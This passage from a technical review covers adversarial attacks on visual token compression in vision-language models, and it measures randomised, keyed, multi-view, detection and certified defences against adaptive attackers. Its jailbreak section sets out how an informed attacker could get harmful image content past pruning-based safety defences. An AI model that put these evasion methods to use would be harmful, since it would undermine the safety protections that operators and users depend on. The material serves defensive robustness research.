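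When K depends on load, even an attacker with all the weights, code and settings would not know K itself, only the rule that links it to load and how busy the service usually is. They would have to choose a perturbation before knowing the budget, as CAGE's attacker does. If the tester gives CAGE the real probability of each budget, not knowing K becomes a realistic limit on any attacker who sends a single image at an unpredictable moment, rather than an artificial handicap.

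Uncertainty of this kind can protect a system, but it is different from secrecy. A key is something the defender knows and the attacker doesn't. Here neither side knows the budget in advance, so the operator has no secret to guard or to replace after a leak. The protection has to come from how unpredictable the load is.

Load is often predictable. Suppose a service uses a budget of 192 tokens for twelve quiet hours a day and 64 for twelve busy ones. An attacker who knows nothing about the schedule is missing one bit of information about which budget is in use. An attacker who can tell quiet hours from busy ones with 90% accuracy is missing only about 0.47 bits, and one who can always tell them apart is missing none. An attacker may also be able to wait for a busy hour, or add to the load by sending many requests.

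A defender can benefit from a choice that even the defender can't predict, just as a penalty taker in football may do well to pick a side at random at the last moment. The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues allow such fresh randomness, provided the attacker knows the probabilities. The penalty taker sets those probabilities, but the customers of a busy service largely determine how often each budget occurs, and the attacker can be one of them. An operator who wants real unpredictability would do better to randomise deliberately.

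A budget that varies with load may also help the attacker. Overestimating K usually weakens an attack less than underestimating it does, so an attacker who prepares an image for quiet hours, when K is highest, can expect most of the damage to carry over to busy hours.

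## Defences that change the token choice, and attackers who know them

An operator who deliberately randomises can publish the whole method, including the probability of every outcome, and keep only the draw for the next image secret, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. A random choice of tokens can also have far more bits of entropy than a choice of token budget K. But the entropy helps only if an attack that works for one draw tends to fail for another.

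### Attacking an average

An attacker who can't predict the draw can still make practice draws, because the method is public. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) turned this into a standard technique, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the average loss over all possible draws r:

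average over r of [ L(f(x + δ, r), y) ]

In each round of projected gradient descent, the attacker makes perhaps 30 draws, computes the gradient for each and steps in the direction of the average. If raising a pixel value changes the loss by +3, +2 and −1 under three draws, the average is positive, so the attacker raises it. The resulting image works for many draws, though it may not be the best for any particular draw.

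Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) proposed one of the best-known random defences in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Before classifying an image, they resized it to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame. This allows 12,528 outcomes, or about 13.6 bits. In their own tests, the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy even against an attack tuned to a small fixed set of outcomes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead averaged over fresh random draws and reduced accuracy to 0% with ε = 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times in a row.

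Randomisation can still help in principle. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization Matters* that, under mild conditions on the data, some randomised classifier does better against a strong attacker than any given deterministic one. As in the example with two possible budgets, there may be no single perturbation that fools every classifier in a random mixture. The gains they measured in practice are less certain, because Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that attacks using averaged gradients can miss perturbations that fool such mixtures. Under a better attack, the mixtures were more vulnerable than an ordinary adversarially trained model.

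Attackers can also retry. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that designers should avoid randomness where they can. If an attacked image fools a model on 10% of random draws, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A deterministic model would give the same answer all 20 times.

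An operator could prevent simple retries by computing the draw from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same draw. But an attacker could still get a new draw by slightly changing one pixel.

### Classifiers with a secret key

Some researchers have given classifiers a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) cite Kerckhoffs in *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks*. They assume the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the classifier's outputs, but doesn't know the key that determines how the system scrambles its input.

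AprilPyone and Kiya developed the idea in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020). In one version, the key is a permutation that shuffles the pixel values within every small block, and the operator trains the classifier on shuffled images. A block of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours has 48 values, so there are 48! possible keys, or about 203 bits. Another version, in which the key encrypts pixel values, reached 92.30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.48% under projected gradient descent with ε = 8/255. The second figure was far higher than that of any adversarially trained classifier.

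The result did not hold up against later attacks. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that trains a substitute for the secret transformation without the key. It defeated an existing keyed defence. In 2023, AprilPyone and Kiya wrote that carefully designed adaptive attacks could bypass their earlier method, and proposed a new one.

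The key was large, random and independent of the published design, so its size wasn't the problem. A keyed classifier has to recognise a cat as a cat under every key, so an attacker can exploit what all these classifiers have in common and ignore the key. In encryption, by contrast, the same message encrypted under two different keys should produce outputs that look unrelated.

### A random draw from the top 2K tokens

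Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried a similar idea on token compression. Their stochastic candidate pool takes the 2K tokens with the most attention and keeps a random half, instead of always keeping the top K. With K = 64, there are C(128, 64) possible draws, or about 124 bits, nearly as many as in a modern cipher key. Their second defence, robustness-aware selection, gives priority to tokens whose attention stays stable when the image changes slightly. The table gives accuracy on VQA-v2 under CAGE, for LLaVA with VisionZip. The bits are calculated from the pool size.

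| Tokens kept | Bits in the random draw | No defence (%) | Random draw (%) | Stable attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 379 | 46.5 | 48.6 | 49.9 |
| 128 | 252 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| 64 | 124 | 43.0 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| 32 | 61 | 43.1 | 46.1 | 45.3 |
| 16 | 29 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 45.5 |

At K = 64, the random draw raises accuracy by only 3.6 points. The model gets 44.3% right without any image. With the defence, an attacked image adds 2.3 points to that, compared with about 25 points for a clean image.

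The 124 bits give so little protection because CAGE spreads its distortion over all the tokens that might survive, so the attacker doesn't need to know which ones the model will draw. The pool contains only tokens near the top of the ranking. Under CAGE's usual range of budgets, even the lowest-ranked token in the pool has a weight of 65/177, or 0.37, compared with 1 for the highest-ranked. Almost all of the roughly 10³⁷ possible draws also contain a similar mixture of badly and less badly distorted tokens. On average, 32 of the 64 kept tokens come from the upper half of the pool, and in about 98% of draws the number is between 26 and 38.

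Some of the 3.6 points may not come from randomness. The random draw replaces about half of the most attended tokens with lower-ranked ones, which CAGE distorts less. A fixed rule that kept every second token of the top 128 would do much the same without randomness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't report testing such a rule. Small differences also call for caution. Neither defence should matter when the model keeps all 576 tokens, yet accuracy under attack was then 49.4% without a defence, 50.7% with the random draw and 48.2% with the preference for stable tokens.

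The second defence adds faint random noise to four copies of the image and computes each token's attention in every copy. A token's score is its average attention minus twice the standard deviation. Suppose one token averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.02, so the second token now ranks higher. This defence does better than the random draw at every budget except 32, although its only randomness is the noise used to estimate stability.

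Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider both defences insufficient. They say that stable tokens often show plain background, so preferring them discards evidence the model needs and substantially lowers clean accuracy. But in their own figures, clean accuracy falls by at most only 1.5 points with the preference for stable tokens and 0.6 points with the random draw.

A more serious limitation is that they report no attack adapted to either defence. The table shows how CAGE does when its attacker is unaware of the change. Adapting to the random draw would be easy, and the attacker wouldn't even need practice draws. A token with rank r enters the pool if r < 2K and then survives with probability 1/2, so its survival probability becomes

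π = ½ × P(K > r/2)

For budgets from 16 to 192, a token ranked 200 now has a survival probability of 0.26, whereas CAGE originally gave it a weight of zero. The attacker could adapt to the other defence by computing the attention scores on noisy copies, as the defender does, and pushing distorted tokens towards scores that are both high and stable. Nobody has run these attacks yet, so the gains of a few points are upper estimates of what the defences achieve against an informed attacker.

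### Four views of the same image

Li and colleagues did run an adapted attack. Their defence, Translation-Consensus Selection, is meant to stop CIRA, which lowers the ranking of important tokens so that the compressor discards them. It relies on the observation that genuine importance survives a small shift of the image, while CIRA's changes to the ranking often don't. It works as follows:

1. Make four views of the image: the original, one shifted 7 pixels horizontally, one shifted 7 pixels vertically and one shifted both ways. Seven pixels is half a patch.
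2. Run all four through the vision encoder and compute the attention scores.
3. Map the scores of the shifted views back to the original grid.
4. Convert each token's rank in each view into a number from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and average the four numbers.
5. Keep the K tokens with the highest averages, using their vectors from the unshifted view.

Suppose an attack lifts a useless token to 10th in the original view, but the token ranks only 400th in the other three. Its average score is (0.984 + 3 × 0.306) / 4, or about 0.48, well below the 0.83 of a token that ranks 100th in every view. Averaging ranks rather than raw attention also prevents one view with unusually large attention values from dominating.

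The measurements fit this explanation. At K = 32, 88% of the tokens that CIRA had brought into the top K belonged there in only one of the four views. Fewer than 2.5% belonged there in all four views at any budget, compared with 20% to 44% of the top tokens of clean images, depending on the budget.

Li and colleagues tested the defence on LLaVA with VisionZip. It cut CIRA's mean rate of compression-specific failures from 18.2% to 3.4%. On TextVQA with 32 tokens, it raised accuracy under attack from 26.1% to 45.5%, about the same as on clean images. Average clean accuracy changed by at most about half a point on each benchmark. The defence added no computation to the language model, but the vision encoder had to process four views instead of one.

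The defence appeared almost fully effective in that test, but Li and colleagues point out that it is deterministic and public, so an attacker can prepare for it. Their adaptive version of CIRA computes its loss for each of the four views and averages the results to produce a single perturbation. This is expectation over transformation with four known transformations. The attacker has the same access, perturbation bound and number of steps as before.

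The table gives the rates of compression-specific failures in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Tokens kept | CIRA, no defence | CIRA, with defence | Adaptive CIRA, no defence | Adaptive CIRA, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 21.6 | 13.2 |
| 32 | 26.9 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 22.0 |
| Average | 18.2 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 12.7 |

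The defence still helps against the adaptive attack, but much less than the first test suggested. The fairest comparison uses the stronger attack in each case, which is ordinary CIRA without the defence and adaptive CIRA with it. On that comparison, the defence lowers the mean failure rate from 18.2% to 12.7%, a reduction of 5.5 points. The first test showed a reduction of 14.8 points, so nearly two thirds of the apparent protection depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

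The defence's remaining benefit against the adaptive attack comes mostly at 64 and 32 tokens. With 192 tokens, adaptive CIRA is about equally effective with and without the defence. However, preparing for four views makes it weaker at that budget than ordinary CIRA is against an undefended model. On TextVQA with 32 tokens, where the defence had seemed to restore clean accuracy, it raises accuracy under the adaptive attack only from 26.7% to 33.0%.

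Adaptive CIRA recovers some of the attack's effectiveness by disrupting the token rankings despite the defence. Under ordinary CIRA, 0.3% to 12.3% of an image's original top K tokens keep their places without the defence, and 63% to 71% keep them with it. Under adaptive CIRA, only 6.5% to 35% keep their places with the defence.

The 12.7% is also a lower limit on what an informed attacker can achieve. Li and colleagues gave the adaptive attack the same 100 steps as the original, although it has to work on four views at once. It also doesn't optimise the averaged ranks that determine which tokens survive. Tramèr and colleagues found that the adaptive attacks designers run on their own defences are often too weak, so more steps or a better loss might raise the rate.

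An operator might respond by drawing the shifts at random for each image. With horizontal and vertical shifts of 0 to 13 pixels, a single view has 196 possible positions, or 7.6 bits of randomness. Li and colleagues don't test this. An attacker would have to average over random shifts instead of four fixed ones, which might be harder. But Xie and colleagues' defence, which randomly resizes and places the image, failed against this kind of averaging.

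### Masks and detectors

Other defences try to find the attack and remove it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested masks against CAA, which makes unimportant patches outrank important ones. Without a defence, the attack reduced the compressed LLaVA's accuracy from 84.1% on clean images to 33.7%. Masking the highest-ranked regions raised accuracy under attack to 66.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 65.5%, because those regions normally contain what the question is about. Masking the lowest-ranked regions kept clean accuracy at 83.6% but hardly affected the attack, because the manipulated tokens had already risen to the top of the ranking.

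Using a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, to choose unimportant regions to mask worked slightly better, with 39.8% accuracy under attack. Masking random regions did about as well, at 40.4%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call these defences adaptive because the defender knows how CAA works. The attacker doesn't know about the masks, so even these poor results may overstate how well the defences would work against an attacker who does.

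CAA was also hard to detect. One method compares an image with slightly blurred, rotated or compressed copies, on the theory that an attacked image will change more, but clean and attacked images gave largely overlapping results. A detector based on changes in the model's answers did no better than guessing.

CAGE is easier to detect because it spreads attention more evenly over the image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' detector flags an image when the four most attended tokens receive a low total share of attention. It caught 91% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. When they set the threshold using VEAttack instead of CAGE, it caught 93% but wrongly flagged 8.3% of clean images.

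These rates would be impractical on a busy service. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with the first set of rates flags about 30 clean images for every attacked one. The test with VEAttack also covers only a defender who calibrates on the wrong attack. It doesn't include an attacker who knows the detector and adds a loss term to keep attention concentrated on four tokens. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors in 2017 by taking the detector into account in this way.

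### Does compression itself protect?

Two papers from 2026 each propose a new rule for choosing tokens as a defence, but they seem to disagree about whether discarding tokens makes a model safer. Both deal mainly with jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse), so their figures can't be compared with robust accuracy figures.

*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* is based on the idea that some visual tokens fit poorly with the language model's representation of text and interfere with its safety training. Its rule, OOD-VTP, works at a middle layer of the language model. For each visual token, it finds the strongest attention the token receives from any word in the second half of the text, then drops the tokens for which this maximum is lowest. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average refusal rate over three jailbreak benchmarks rose from 20.4% to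 33.7%, and the share of harmless outputs from 40.0% to 50.1%.

The title is broader than the evidence supports. Four existing compressors left the share of harmless outputs on Qwen2.5-VL about the same or lowered it. FastV reduced the refusal rate on the SafeBench benchmark from 19% to zero. Dropping the tokens that OOD-VTP would keep also made the model less safe, and random pruning fell between this reversed selection and OOD-VTP's own. So the protection comes from which tokens are kept, not from having fewer of them. OOD-VTP's selection also lowered the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, from 861 to 753.

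The attackers in the main OOD-VTP experiments did not know its pruning rule. The jailbreak benchmarks are fixed collections, and an additional test used images computed against an older model, Qwen2-VL. Without any defence, Qwen2.5-VL already refused over 90% of the requests paired with those images. OOD-VTP raised this to between 97% and 99%, but that is little evidence of how it would perform against a stronger attack. An attacker who knew the rule would have an obvious target, because it ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive from text, much as FastV does. CAA manipulates this kind of ranking. To get harmful tokens past OOD-VTP, the attacker would try to make at least one word late in the prompt attend to them strongly.

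Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* that ordinary compressors made LLaVA-1.5 easier to jailbreak. Jailbreaks succeeded 54.0% of the time without compression, and between 59.8% and 63.2% of the time with six compressors that each removed 75% of the tokens. With random pruning at the same rate, they succeeded 52.7% of the time.

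Their explanation is that harmful content tends to be in the foreground, which compressors keep, while harmless background dilutes the attention it receives. They describe this with a ratio:

ρ = S / (S + N)

where S is the attention weight of the harmful tokens and N that of the rest. If S = 2 and N = 8, ρ is 0.2. A compressor that removes three quarters of the background weight and no harmful tokens raises ρ to 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. Random pruning shrinks both parts about equally and leaves ρ near 0.2. To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues changed how sharply the compressed model concentrated its attention on image tokens. As attention became more concentrated, the jailbreak rate rose from 58% to 65%.

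Jailbreaks succeeded less often against two other models, LLaVA-MQT (46.8%) and LLaVA-Mini (32.0%), which fuse the whole image into a few tokens. Wang and colleagues think the fusing helps by keeping attention balanced. But developers trained these models to work with so few tokens, so the differences could also come from training.

The defence Safety-Aware Pruning identifies kept tokens that attract a lot of attention and point away from a "safe" direction. It then restores some of the discarded background and shifts attention towards it. This reportedly reduces the jailbreak success rate by up to 62%. In the stated threat model, the attacker knows neither the pruning strategy nor the defence, so the figure applies only to uninformed attackers.

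An informed attacker could plausibly respond to this defence too. The defender computes the safe direction once, from a fixed instruction to answer safely and accurately, and reuses it for every image. Anyone with a copy of the model and the instruction could compute the same direction and push harmful tokens towards it.

In both papers, the effect of compression on safety depends on which tokens are removed, so the two agree more than their titles suggest. On four general benchmarks, LLaVA's average score was 64.5% without compression and 63.0% with a random quarter of its tokens. A model that picks tokens entirely at random has no ranking for CIRA or CAA to manipulate, but an attacker could still distort all the tokens, as VEAttack does.

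### Guarantees that need no secret

Random removal can also support a proof, if it happens early enough. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), Levine and Feizi classify many copies of an image, each showing only k randomly chosen pixels out of d, and take a vote. Suppose an attacker may change ρ pixels in any way they like (ρ here is a number of pixels, not a ratio of attention). The probability that a random copy shows at least one of them is

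Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

The changes can't affect any other copy. An attacker can therefore take at most a share Δ of the votes away from the winning answer, and if that answer has more than 1/2 + Δ, it wins whatever the attacker does. The attacker may know the method, the model's weights and k. (The defender estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small, stated chance of error.)

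The same calculation works for the 576 patches of a LLaVA image. If each copy shows 64 patches and the attacker changes one, Δ is 11%, so the winning answer needs just over 61% of the votes. With three changed patches it needs about 80%, and with five about 95%. With six, Δ exceeds one half and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Showing only 16 patches would allow a guarantee against up to 24 changed ones, if the vote was almost unanimous and the model could still answer from so few patches.

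Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) used a related method in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. They classify an image once for each possible position of a narrow visible strip, so nothing is random, and count each result as a vote. If a strip is 19 pixels wide and the attacker controls a square 32 pixels wide, the square touches at most 50 of the 224 strips of a 224-pixel image. Each vote the attacker changes can reduce the leading answer's margin by two, so the attacker can't change an answer that leads by more than 100 votes. Their encoder skips the hidden patches, which saves computing time.

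None of the compressors tested with CAGE and CIRA can offer this guarantee, because they remove tokens after the encoder has mixed them. The random draw from the top 2K tokens has the same problem. The guarantee also doesn't cover the attacker in most of these tests. CAGE and CIRA may change every pixel slightly, so every copy would contain changed pixels, Δ would be 1, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

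A different certificate covers small changes to the whole image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. The size of that answer's lead is used to calculate a distance within which no perturbation can change the result. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works internally, so an operator could apply it to a compressed model and publish the mechanism and K.

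Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended such certificates to vision-language models in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so they first sort the answers into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and then count votes. They also argue that the method needs far fewer copies than earlier work used. But even 100 copies would take much more computing time than compression saves.

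The guaranteed distances are also short. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, for perturbations with a length of up to 0.5. The length is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes all 338,688 values of a LLaVA image by 2/255 has a length of about 4.6, roughly nine times that limit. Neither Zhang, Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a certificate for a compressed model at the perturbation bounds they tested.
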